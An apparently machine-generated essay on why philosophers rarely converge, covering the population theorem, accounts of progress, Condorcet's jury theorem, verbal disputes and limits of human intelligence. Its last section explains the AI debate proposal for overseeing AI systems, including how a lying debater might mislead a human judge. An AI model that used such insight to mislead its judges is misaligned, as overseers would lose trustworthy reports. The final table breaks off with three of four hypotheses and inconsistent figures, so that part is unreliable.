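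Total utilitarians, who rank populations by their total well-being, accept the conclusion. Average utilitarians reject dominance addition, because the average in A+ is only 2. But their view has the awkward implication that adding a thousand people in agony, at −100, to population A is better than adding the 99 million at 1, because the first lowers the average only to 99.8 and the second lowers it to about 2. Others, such as Larry Temkin, question transitivity. They can say that A+ is better than A, Z better than A+, and A better than Z, but then each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others.

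Everyone in this dispute can accept the proof. Like Gettier's case against the old definition of knowledge, it rules something out, but only a combination of views and no single one. Someone who takes a side on each of the three principles and on the Repugnant Conclusion has sixteen possible positions, and the theorem eliminates one. This fits the remark in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers eliminate positions only "in small fragments at a time". Chalmers adds that the same process repeats within each surviving view, so the set of tenable positions becomes more intricate without getting much smaller. The theorem still achieved more than this count suggests, because the combination it eliminated was probably the one most people would have chosen.

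### Progress as understanding

If elimination, new arguments and new distinctions all count as progress, an account of progress needs a way to compare them. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues object in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* that a mere list of achievements doesn't provide one. If philosophers in one period developed new methods and those in another explored a new theory, the list doesn't show which period achieved more.

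They propose measuring philosophical progress on a phenomenon solely by the extent to which philosophers put people in a position to understand it better, usually by making ideas publicly available. To understand something, in their sense, is to have an accurate and comprehensive picture of what it depends on, what depends on it, and what it does not depend on. People can have this understanding without knowing, or even believing, that the picture is correct.

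The population theorem, for example, shows that the Repugnant Conclusion isn't a problem only for people who rank outcomes by their total well-being, since the proof never assumes that a larger total is always better. Dellsén and colleagues are mainly concerned with dependence in the world, such as the way an effect depends on its cause, while the theorem concerns which claims follow from others. But they distinguish what constitutes progress from what promotes it. Experiments promote progress in science by leading to better theories, and a proof could promote progress in ethics by helping people see what makes one population better than another.

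This account explains why philosophers value such different kinds of work. It is less useful for measuring their progress, because only an accurate picture counts as progress. Physicalists and dualists disagree about whether consciousness depends wholly on the brain, so at least one side has a central part of the picture wrong. If someone has already published the correct theory of consciousness, philosophers may have made great progress on the subject, even though most of them reject that theory and nobody can show which one it is.

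### Stable positions and explanations

Helen Beebee (2018) avoids this difficulty by not requiring accuracy. She takes her aim for philosophy from David Lewis, who wrote about finding out which "equilibria", or sets of views that fit together, can withstand examination. As Dellsén and colleagues describe her proposal, which she calls equilibrism, philosophers make progress by identifying these equilibria and make no further progress by asking which is best.

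On this view, the theorem is a clear success because it shows that nobody can stably hold all three principles and reject the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism may be one equilibrium, and a theory that gives up dominance addition another. Philosophers can agree that both are stable even if they never agree on which to adopt. Lewis thought that arguments reveal what someone must accept to hold a position, and Beebee takes this to be the purpose of philosophy as a whole.

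Dellsén and colleagues object that, on Beebee's proposal, philosophers could make progress while their theories became much less accurate. They also doubt that anyone can separate philosophy from science sharply enough to give them different aims, since philosophers use scientific results as premises and scientists rely on philosophical assumptions. If physicists should aim for a true theory of time, it is odd to ask only for stability from a philosopher who defends part of the same theory. Beebee's proposal also faces the practical problem that someone can keep almost any view stable by accepting enough unwelcome consequences, so the value of stability depends heavily on how severely the view is examined.

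Robert Nozick moved away from arguments meant to compel belief for a different reason. He thought that trying to force people to believe things was not a nice way to treat them. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he set out to explain how things are possible when something seems to rule them out. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, quotes him saying that he did not ask readers to believe his explanations, or "think it important for me to believe them correct, either."

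Nozick's treatment of scepticism is the best-known example. The sceptic asks how you can know that you are reading if a brain kept alive in a vat and fed false experiences could believe the same thing. Nozick suggested that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. If you were swimming instead, you would not believe that you were reading, so you can know that you are reading. But if you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you weren't one, so you cannot know that you aren't. Nozick could therefore accept the sceptic's point about the vat without giving up ordinary knowledge.

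The explanation implies that you can know you are reading a book in your chair, know that a brain in a vat could not be doing so, and still not know that you aren't a brain in a vat. Many philosophers find this unacceptable. Nozick could reply that the explanation was still worth having because it revealed a possible answer that few had considered. But several incompatible explanations of how we know things could all be possible, and at most one of them can be true.

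### Attacks on the yardstick

Beebee and Nozick offer other aims for philosophy. Keren argues that convergence is the wrong test of progress, because philosophers mainly want to understand problems. He imagines that a certain kind of brain activity occurs only when a person is considering a true philosophical claim, and then offers a choice between two societies. Members of the Association of Really Good Familiar Philosophy use ordinary arguments and understand the problems better and better, but rarely learn the answers. Members of the Association of Really Good Opaque Philosophy learn the answers from brain activity, but never learn why they are true. Keren would choose familiar philosophy and, judging from the responses he has had, he thinks most philosophers would too.

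He finds the same preference in how people use arguments. Mathematicians often look for new proofs of results they already know, because a new proof can show why a result holds. An argument from brain activity might meet van Inwagen's standard by converting every ideal agnostic, yet it would not help anyone understand the problem.

The evidence from the two societies is informal, and Keren skews the choice between them by stipulating that the opaque philosophers never use their answers to work out why those answers are true. Without that rule, many people would surely take the answers and then look for explanations. The example shows that philosophers want more than bare answers, but not that they want understanding instead of answers. Chalmers could say that he wants to know both whether physicalism is true and why.

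Keren is more convincing on how understanding can grow while disagreement continues. People can settle smaller questions, or recognise the importance of a question they had ignored. They can discover that their beliefs conflict and suspend judgement, as someone might after learning of the population theorem, even if they give up a true belief by doing so. They can also replace a false theory with one closer to the truth, as Copernicus did when he put the earth in a circular orbit around the sun. In philosophy this last kind of improvement is hard to confirm because nobody has an agreed correct theory to compare the new one with, but the other three are easier to recognise.

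Keren also disputes Chalmers's claim that philosophers disagree because their premises are easy to deny. Scientists who report that they have repeated an experiment assume that there is an external world and that the past was real. If those assumptions were easy to deny, the experimental result would be too. Keren infers that philosophers lose less by denying a premise, because exploring the denial helps people understand the problem, whereas scientists have to take a good deal for granted to get anywhere. This may be right about assumptions that philosophers and scientists share, but the arguments that divide philosophers usually need a further premise that physicists don't need, such as that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible.

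Helton goes further and suggests that agreement might be a defect. She uses "pro-convergence thesis" for the view that ideal progress in philosophy would bring significant agreement on the core questions. She asks readers to imagine two very large communities of philosophers that last for centuries. One broadly agrees about what we can know, how we should live and what exists, and argues over details. The other never settles anything for long, and each generation overturns its predecessors' favourite assumptions. Helton finds it obvious that the community in agreement has gone wrong somewhere, while the divided one might be ideal.

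She would remain suspicious even if nobody in the community were under pressure to conform and everyone had reached agreement through compelling reasons. She argues that even philosophers who don't share this suspicion should admit that it is very hard to imagine how a huge community could come to a lasting agreement using anything like our present methods. She concludes that either agreement on the core questions is a sign that something is wrong, or our methods are so crude that no amount of skill in using them will produce ideal philosophy. She calls the second possibility "philosophical primitivism" and expects many people to find it hard to accept.

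Some defenders of convergence may readily accept it. Chalmers, for example, already thinks that philosophers' methods are too weak to settle big questions. Others can resist both options, because failing to imagine how something could happen is weak evidence that it couldn't. Helton herself mentions people who dreamed of flying machines with no idea how to build one. Her intuition also seems to depend on the question. It has some force when the question is whether numbers exist, but a community that never stopped changing its mind about whether slavery is wrong would seem worse for doing so. Helton allows for this by limiting her claim to some areas of philosophy and suggesting that applied ethics may be different, but her own list of core questions includes "How should we live?"

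Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, asks whether agreement would be evidence of truth even if philosophers achieved it. She starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that several people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a probability p of being right. With three people, the majority is right with probability

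p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to majority votes among people who judge independently. If each of three people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has a 64.8% chance, slightly better than any one member. With 101 such people, the chance rises to about 98%. But if each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 people is right only about 2% of the time. Later versions of the theorem require only that the members' average chance of being right be above 50%.

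Smith doubts that we can assume this of philosophers, because people tend to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe, which is known as myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later research found little or no link between this bias and intelligence.

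A simple model shows what follows. Suppose that a share s of philosophers begin with the right answer. Those people end with it with probability a, and the rest come round to it with probability b. The average chance of being right at the end is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b

If philosophers keep their original view 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, then those who start out right have an 80% chance of ending up right, and those who start out wrong have a 20% chance. Their average chance of being right is above one half only if most of them started out right, and we usually cannot know that without knowing the answer. Smith concludes that agreement on a philosophical question generally gives us no reason to believe the answer. She thinks scientists avoid the problem because they mostly agree on what counts as evidence and because new data eventually make a false theory too hard to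 defend.

Even biased reasoners could move toward the truth if good arguments had a little more effect on them than bad ones. Suppose 45% of a profession began with the right answer. If 85% of them kept it, and 25% of the others switched to it, 52% of the profession would end with the right answer. Smith can fairly reply that nobody has shown that good philosophical arguments have more effect than bad ones.

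Smith's argument is weaker as a defence of philosophy's progress. Chalmers infers from the lack of agreement that philosophers have not come to agree *on the truth*, and that inference does not depend on agreement being evidence of truth. Smith regards her conclusion as good news because it frees philosophers from a standard they would never meet. But if she is right, philosophers who did agree would still not know whether they had found the answer.

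### Whether giving up on answers lowers philosophy's sights

Chalmers had already granted much of what these three critics want before they wrote. He takes the phrase "large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions" and considers what philosophers have achieved if we drop each condition in turn. Without "large", the shift toward atheism may count. Without "collective", particular people or schools may have found the truth, and on his more optimistic days he thinks he has done so himself on many questions. Without "big", philosophers have settled many smaller matters, including conditional claims like the population theorem. Without "convergence to the truth", they have gained understanding, better arguments, and new methods and ideas.

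He counts all of these as progress. But he thinks truth is arguably the main aim of many parts of philosophy, because philosophers put forward claims as true and argue for them. He suspects that most of them, like him, took up the subject to find out how the mind relates to the body or what we can know. He thinks people who say philosophy was always a search for clarity or enlightenment are settling for a lesser goal after failing to find answers. He accepts that the original hope may have been naive, but he doesn't want philosophers to forget they had it.

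In *The 'P' Word* (2016), Raymond Tallis says Chalmers holds that the search for answers is too "scientistic", but Chalmers attributes that view to others and resists it. Tallis himself holds that insoluble problems are valuable because they make us aware of assumptions we normally don't notice.

Chalmers's guess about his colleagues' motives is open to doubt. Keren cites survey results in which a majority accepted or leaned toward understanding as philosophy's main goal. Helton writes that she was drawn to philosophy partly because its questions seemed both urgent and impossible to settle, though this doesn't show that they have no answers worth finding. Dellsén and colleagues favour understanding but share some of Chalmers's worry. They say that if optimists define progress as whatever philosophers happen to achieve, pessimists will ask why anyone should care about it.

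Philosophers have answered so few big questions that they have little evidence of which preliminary steps lead to an answer. *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, compares this other work to the early stages of building a house, such as surveying the land and pouring the foundation. But we know that those steps lead to houses because people have finished many houses. Philosophers can learn from failures, as the post points out, but avoiding known mistakes doesn't guarantee that they get nearer to the truth.

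### Acting on an answer

The difference between these kinds of progress is easiest to see when someone has to act. An official might have to choose between two long-term plans for a country, one that leads to a small population living very well and another that leads to a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

She can learn from the population theorem that her principles conflict and that she has to give one of them up, but not which one. If every position that survives criticism favoured the same plan, she could choose that plan without deciding which position is right. For example, total and average utilitarians would both support a vaccine that improves people's health without changing how many people ever live. But they disagree about these two plans, because the larger population has the higher total welfare and the smaller one has the higher average.

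Understanding helps her more, because she then knows which facts to look for. If she found that most lives under the larger plan would not be worth living, and that their total welfare would be negative, total utilitarians would join average utilitarians in rejecting it. She would then have her answer without settling the philosophical dispute. If the lives would be worth living, the dispute would still leave her without an answer.

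An equilibrium gives her a position that she can defend and that is unlikely to surprise her later. A colleague with a different equilibrium could defend the opposite choice just as well, and by Beebee's standard neither would have made a philosophical mistake. An explanation of Nozick's kind might show her how a larger population could be better even though nobody would have been worse off without it. That would remove one objection to the larger plan without showing that the plan is right.

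She also has a good reason to prefer the society that Keren's philosophers rejected. A reliable report that total utilitarianism is true would tell her which plan to choose, even if nobody could explain why it is true. She would want the explanation too, since an unexplained answer to one question may be hard to apply to the next, but she would accept the answer without it if she had to decide tomorrow.

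*Are Philosophers Absurd?* argues that a community of researchers can answer a big question while the wider profession remains divided. Perhaps one such group has already worked out how to compare populations. But the paper concedes that any given philosopher is unlikely to be in the right group, and the official is in no better position to identify it. She could try to weight each theory by its probability of being true, but if Smith is right, she cannot find those probabilities by counting the philosophers on each side.

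## Why philosophers do not converge

The official would know better how to proceed if she knew why philosophers disagree. If neither plan is objectively better, she can stop trying to find out which is. If philosophers just mean different things by "better", she can ask them to state their views without that word. And if the question is too hard for humans to answer, more study will not help her.

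Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* considers seven explanations, including the loss of answerable questions to new sciences. He thinks all seven may be partly right, but that nobody has yet found a distinctive feature of philosophical questions that explains why philosophical arguments can so often be resisted by denying a premise.

### No objective truth

Anti-realism about a domain is the view that it has no objective truths. If it is true, there is no reason to expect opinions in that domain to converge, because there is no objective truth to draw them together. Chalmers has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics and about some questions of what exists. The explanation fits ethics well, because two people could agree on every fact about an official's plans and still rank them differently.

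Anti-realism explains the wider pattern of disagreement less well. If philosophers disagreed because their questions had no objective answers, they should be more divided over what someone ought to do than over whether the mind is physical, since anti-realism is more plausible about ethics. But in the 2009 survey, 68% of respondents would divert the trolley and only 8% would not, while they were much more divided over physicalism. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a God, a question that seems to have an answer.

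Chalmers adds that moral anti-realism does not explain the dispute over moral realism itself. If there are no objective moral truths, that is a fact on which philosophers have failed to agree. Chalmers finds it implausible to go further and deny that any philosophical question has an objective answer. That denial is also a philosophical claim, so by its own standard it would not be objectively true.

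### Verbal disputes

William James described people arguing about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel on the trunk, which keeps the tree between them. The man does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they distinguish the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

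Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. He offers a test for finding such disputes:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word over which the parties still disagree, where the new disagreement is not verbal and is part of the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence. If there is none, the original dispute was probably verbal.

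A compatibilist and an incompatibilist who stop using the term "free will" may still disagree about whether people could be morally responsible if earlier causes determined everything they did. In that case their dispute is real, unless "morally responsible" is also ambiguous. Or they may agree that determinism allows a weaker kind of responsibility but not a stronger kind, under which wrongdoers deserve retribution. Then they disagree only about which kind the term "free will" requires.

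Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may have had the first sort of dispute, and J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom the second, so whether the free will dispute is verbal depends on which philosophers are having it.

When philosophers define a word differently, they can replace it with two new ones. For example, they might call the ability to do what one wants "freedom-1" and the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices "freedom-2". They can then ask which kind of freedom people value, or which kind moral responsibility requires. If they agree on all such questions, they have no reason to keep arguing about what freedom is.

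Some disputes about the mind may also be verbal. Illusionists say there are no conscious states, because consciousness would need features that nothing physical has. Other physicalists say conscious states exist and are physical. David Papineau argues in *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* that the two sides disagree only about how to make a vague term precise, and should stop looking for arguments to settle it.

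Rudolf Carnap tried to dissolve the mind-body problem and the problem of the external world as verbal disputes. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says that more philosophical disputes are substantive than Carnap thought. After the parties clarify their terms, they often still disagree, but they can state their disagreement more precisely.

The test can also fail when a language has too few words to restate a dispute. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who barred it could no longer say what they disagreed about, even if their dispute was real. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with especially basic concepts. But some of the big questions, such as what we ought to do, seem to depend on such concepts, so the test may not show whether disputes about them are verbal. Chalmers has to judge these cases in other ways, and he finds it implausible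 that the mind-body problem or many questions about how to act are verbal. He seems right at least about the questions of how to act, because two people who disagree about whether to divert the trolley would do different things at the switch, whatever words they used.

### Distance from data

Philosophers may fail to converge because their claims are too remote from observation for anyone to check, but Chalmers concludes that this explanation mostly restates the problem. He argues that mathematics and many scientific claims about the distant past or the very small are also remote from observation. He also notes that social scientists have converged much less than physicists, although they work closer to their data than philosophers do.

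It becomes more informative if what matters is whether the evidence favours one theory over its rivals, and not how remote the theory is. For two rival theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

If two theories make the evidence equally likely, the evidence does not change the odds between them. This is roughly true of physicalism and the view that experience is non-physical but has no physical effects, since both lead us to expect the same brain scans and behaviour. Someone who starts out thinking physicalism is four times as likely as its rival will go on thinking so, and an opponent who starts with the reverse odds will keep them too. Cosmologists also disagreed about whether the universe began in a hot, dense state, but that theory led them to expect faint radiation from every part of the sky. The discovery of this radiation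 in the 1960s persuaded most of them that the theory was right.

Physicists' disagreement about how to interpret quantum mechanics supports this version of the explanation, because the main interpretations mostly predict the same experimental results. Mathematics fits it less well. Mathematicians also seldom rely on observations, but nearly all of them accept the same axioms and rules of proof. We would still need to explain why philosophers have nothing similar.

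### Incentives and trust

Philosophers might disagree because of how their profession works. Chalmers mentions that they may gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, tolerate more dissent, or have learned to demand more before accepting a view. Influential people also clearly affect opinion. In 1951 Quine attacked the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what their words mean (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), and all other truths. The distinction was unpopular for decades, and Chalmers thinks this was partly because of Quine's powerful position and influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of the target group accepted the distinction.

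In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross says that philosophers now divide their work into small specialised questions, as scientists do, but are reluctant to take one another's answers on trust. For example, a consequentialist has to say which consequences matter. If well-being matters, she needs to know what it consists of, how to measure it, and whether other species have it in the same way as people. Each question has its own literature, and nobody could read it all. But if she adopted another expert's answer, many of her colleagues would think she had failed to do philosophy.

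However, much of this specialised work never helps anyone answer the question that prompted it. Ross compares philosophy with Alexander Bird's account of science. On that account, a scientific community can know a published result that no living scientist remembers, as long as scientists would find and accept it when they needed it. Moral philosophers are not disposed to accept each other's published conclusions in this way. If they were, they would have to accept many that contradict one another.

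This last point suggests that the distrust is partly a result of disagreement. As Ross says, it would be arbitrary to adopt one colleague's theory of right action when the next colleague would probably give a different answer. Ross thinks trust is reasonable among people who share assumptions and methods, as when one social choice theorist relies on another's proof from axioms they both accept. Such trust would help each group develop its own theory but would not bring rival groups closer together.

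If philosophers trusted each other's findings more, they would also spread more mistakes. Suppose the answer to a big question depends on fifty smaller findings, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all fifty are right is about 60%. If each finding has a 95% chance instead, the chance that all are right falls to about 8%. Philosophers would have to become very reliable on small questions before they could safely combine so many answers.

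Scientists also have careers, rivalries and powerful colleagues. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such factors alone explain why biologists completed the human genome project while philosophers have not solved the mind-body problem.

### Temperament and experience

James thought temperament influenced philosophers more strongly than any of their stated premises. He contrasted "tender-minded" philosophers, who tend to be optimistic and religious and to believe in free will, with "tough-minded" ones, who tend to be pessimistic, irreligious and fatalistic.

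Yaden and Anderson tested parts of this idea in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021). They emailed a survey to 3,683 people, mostly in leading philosophy departments, and also advertised it online. Their final sample was 314 philosophers, including 264 professors. The participants answered the thirty questions of the 2009 PhilPapers survey and then short questionnaires about their personality, interest in numbers, well-being, politics, drug use and life experiences.

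The survey's thirty questions yield seventy views. Yaden and Anderson compared each trait with all seventy, so they could expect some correlations by chance, and they multiplied each p-value by seventy to correct for this. After the correction, no personality trait correlated significantly with any view, and neither did age, gender or income. The table shows some of the correlations that remained significant. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means that there is none.

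| Trait or experience | Philosophical view | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Religious experience | Theism | 0.63 |
| Religious experience | Physicalism | −0.45 |
| Right-leaning politics | Theism | 0.32 |
| Right-leaning politics | Libertarian free will | 0.30 |
| Satisfaction with life | No free will | −0.24 |
| Interest in numerical information | Consequentialism | 0.22 |
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression | No free will | 0.21 |
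| Use of psychedelics | Moral realism | −0.21 |

Most of these correlations are modest. Consequentialism and an interest in numbers share only about 5% of their variation, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Religious experience and theism share about 40%, but Yaden and Anderson concede that this result is partly a tautology, because people who report a religious experience usually have religious beliefs.

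The study also cannot show what causes what. Depression might make people doubt free will, or doubting free will might make them depressed. The correction was strict enough to miss weak relationships, and the smallest correlation that passed was 0.19. But it adjusted only for the number of views, not the number of traits, so one or two of the results may still be due to chance. Yaden and Anderson conclude that James went too far, though some psychological factors probably play some part in some views.

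Another possibility is that philosophers differ in how carefully they reflect. In one common test, people work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The right answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports two studies of 1,299 philosophers and laypeople in total. Those who did better on such tests were more likely to be atheists. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared after controlling for factors such as numeracy, but less reflective thinking was still linked to belief in God. In Yaden and Anderson's smaller sample, test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a group of views that included theism.

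These findings may help explain who takes which side, but they do not show why arguments fail to change people's minds. Physicists also differ in temperament and religion, but they still agree about atoms. Chalmers suggests that social influences may have more effect where philosophical claims are far from any data, and psychological influences could too. Temperament and experience would then influence the odds philosophers initially give a view, and no later evidence would be strong enough to make them agree.

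### Minds that did not evolve for philosophy

Colin McGinn argued in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) that the lack of progress in philosophy has a Darwinian explanation. As Chalmers reports the idea, we are not good at philosophy because natural selection did not favour philosophical ability, or anything closely linked to it, in our ancestors.

Chalmers objects that evolution did not obviously favour skill in abstract mathematics or theoretical physics either. McGinn's supporters could answer that these skills build on abilities our ancestors used to count things and throw stones. But our ancestors also had to decide whom to blame when something went wrong, and that ability has not led philosophers to agree about free will.

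### Whether the big questions are just out of reach

Chalmers says that McGinn and van Inwagen both think humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. This limit would be unusual, because people understand the questions and can list possible answers. Either physicalism or its denial is true, so many philosophers already believe the right answer about the mind. Humans would lack only the ability to tell which answer is right.

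Van Inwagen argues, as Chalmers reports it, that answering philosophical questions probably takes more intelligence than humans have. He reasons that we are probably not far above the required level, since we would then have made more progress, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if we were only just at it.

We can illustrate the argument with invented numbers. Suppose that, before looking at the history of philosophy, we give a 45% chance that humans are well above the level needed, 10% that they are just at it, and 45% that they are below it. Suppose also that the chance that philosophers would have made so little progress by now is 5% in the first case, 90% in the second and 100% in the third. Given this lack of progress, the chance that humans are below the level rises to 80%, and the chance that they are just at it rises to 16%.

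Chalmers rejects the assumption that it would be a coincidence if humans were just at the level of intelligence needed to answer philosophical questions. Humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, which they have answered slowly and with great effort. He suggests that we may have reached a threshold above which a very wide range of questions gradually comes within reach. So if we start with a 50% chance of being just at the level, and a 25% chance each of being below or above it, the same lack of progress leaves a 63% chance that we are just at it and a 35% chance that we are below it.

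There is some reason to doubt Chalmers's comparison, because we know about the scientific questions that people have answered, but there may be many others that nobody has been clever enough to ask. Overlooking those questions would make humans look better suited to science than they are. Van Inwagen's argument has a different weakness, because it treats all the big questions as equally hard. If they vary in difficulty, we may be able to answer some even if we can't answer others.

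Chalmers claims only that van Inwagen has not shown that philosophical questions are probably beyond human reach. He considers it another big open question whether people can answer them. In the meantime, he recommends working on the assumption that they can, perhaps with new methods and conceptual revolutions.

### What an ideal reasoner could work out

Whether humans can find the answers is a separate question from whether any reasoner could. In *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers defended a scrutability thesis, which he summarises in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* as the claim that all truths follow a priori from the fundamental empirical truths about natural properties and laws. Roughly, someone who knew all those truths and reasoned perfectly could work out everything else without further observation.

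For example, an ideal reasoner who knew where every particle was could work out that a glass contained water. The thesis also covers truths that need no empirical premises, such as those of mathematics, and moral principles if reasoning alone can establish them. Since Chalmers denies that the physical facts guarantee consciousness, he would presumably have to count some truths about experience as fundamental.

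If the thesis is true, philosophers can fail to converge on the truth for four reasons. There may be no truth to find, or they may already agree without realising it because they use words differently. They may lack some of the fundamental empirical truths, or reason imperfectly. Chalmers thinks many of the hardest philosophical questions are hard because of imperfect reasoning.

The thesis could be true even if no argument would win van Inwagen's ideal debate. His agnostics do not know all the fundamental truths, so they might be unable to settle a question that a better-informed reasoner could.

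If the thesis is false, some philosophical truths may be out of reach even for a perfect reasoner who knows every fundamental empirical truth. One could add basic principles about value or existence to the fundamental truths and derive the rest from those, but an ideal reasoner might have no way of knowing the added principles. Chalmers concludes that in that case we should not expect even a community of ideal reasoners to converge on the truth about such matters. Philosophers disagree about the thesis, and therefore about whether ideal reasoners would converge.

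### Where the fault lies

The table groups the explanations by the proposed source of disagreement: the questions, the people who argue, the people who judge the arguments, or the institutions where philosophers work. Philosophers both make and judge arguments, so limited intelligence could affect them in both roles.

| Where the fault lies | Explanation | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
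| The question | There is no objective truth in the domain | Nothing could produce convergence to the truth |
| The question | No available data favour one answer | Someone would have to find evidence or axioms that do |
| The question | The scrutability thesis is false | Even perfect reasoning from all the empirical facts might not be enough |
| The arguers | They use key words in different senses | They would have to restate their views without those words |
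| The arguers and the audience | Human minds did not evolve for philosophy, or are not intelligent enough | People would need better methods or greater intelligence |
| The audience | Temperament and experience affect which premises seem plausible | Listeners would have to correct for these influences |
| The institutions | Philosophers gain from disagreeing and do not rely on each other's findings | The profession would have to reward agreement more and produce findings that others could trust |

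## Whether stronger AI arguers should be expected to do better

Replacing human arguers with far stronger AI systems would remove some causes of disagreement but not others. Such systems might notice verbal disputes sooner, take the whole literature into account, and have no careers to protect. But they could not find an objective truth where none exists. And in AI debate, the people judging the arguments would still have the same temperaments and limits.

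### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, without help. The simplest version has these rules:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
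4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, so that they improve together. People don't have time to judge every debate, but another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most debates for them. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, because training has rewarded answers that hold up against objections.

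Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line from a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, though, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

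Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater proposes a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle those in the class NP. If a second debater then replies, a claim wins if the judge would still accept some opening statement after every possible reply. If perfect debaters take a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

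For example, suppose a debater states how many primes there are below 2^100, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent names that half, and the debater divides it in the same way. After about 100 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A debater who lies about the total will lose to a perfect opponent, even though the judge could never have counted all the primes.

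For human judges, Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, both debaters should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In one game they describe, the judge must decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal one pixel. A debater who falsely says "dog" might have to explain away a green eye as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The lies get harder to keep consistent until a pixel shows that one of them is false.

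Irving and colleagues say that experiments would have to test the claim in each setting. They add that someone could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge's first reaction may be wrong and hard to change.

### AI debate and the ideal debate

AI debate resembles the contest that van Inwagen imagined, but it differs from it on several points.

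| | Ideal debate | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Perfect reasoners | Imperfect systems that may be far more capable than the judge |
| Positions | One defends a claim and the other resists it | Each chooses an answer, and both may choose the same one |
| Who decides | Agnostics as able as the debaters | A human, or a model that predicts human verdicts |
| Starting opinion | No leaning either way | Whatever the judge already believes |
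| Time | Unlimited | A fixed number of short statements |
| Success | The agnostics come to believe the claim | The judge prefers one debater's case |

Very strong AI systems would come closer to van Inwagen's debaters than any philosopher has, but the judge would remain much further from van Inwagen's audience. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training people to judge better. These measures might make the judges more like agnostics, but they wouldn't make them as capable as the debaters.

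On the other hand, AI debate requires less for success. Suppose the best arguments about physicalism would leave an ideal agnostic 60% confident that it is true. By van Inwagen's standard, the case for physicalism has failed, because the agnostic has not come to believe it. But a judge who weighed the arguments equally well would declare the physicalist the winner. If 60% is the right level of confidence, verdicts like this one would be correct six times in ten. So AI debate could do better than chance even if van Inwagen is right that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds. But four in ten of these verdicts would be wrong, and someone who saw only the verdict would not know how close the debate had been.

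A debater can also win by arguing that nobody is in a position to answer the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this argument when the debater can defend it, so that hard questions don't produce false answers. If van Inwagen is right, it might be the winning strategy on every big question, and AI debate would then confirm his conclusion without answering any of those questions. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that we can never know anything for certain.

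Human judges could also come to agree when they shouldn't. If an argument leaves ideal agnostics unconvinced but makes nearly all human judges certain, the humans have become more confident than the argument warrants. Their collective convergence would not assure us that they had converged to the truth.

### What the human record can tell us

An example with invented numbers shows how much we can learn about AI debate from centuries of human disagreement. It starts with four hypotheses about the big questions, each given a 25% chance before we consider that record. Settling a question here means bringing competent judges to a well-founded agreement.

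| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the record if it is true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument could settle the questions | 25% | 0.95 | 30% |
| Stronger arguers could settle them before human judges | 25% | 0.95 | 30% |
| Settling them would take stronger judges as well | 25% | 0.95 | 30% |
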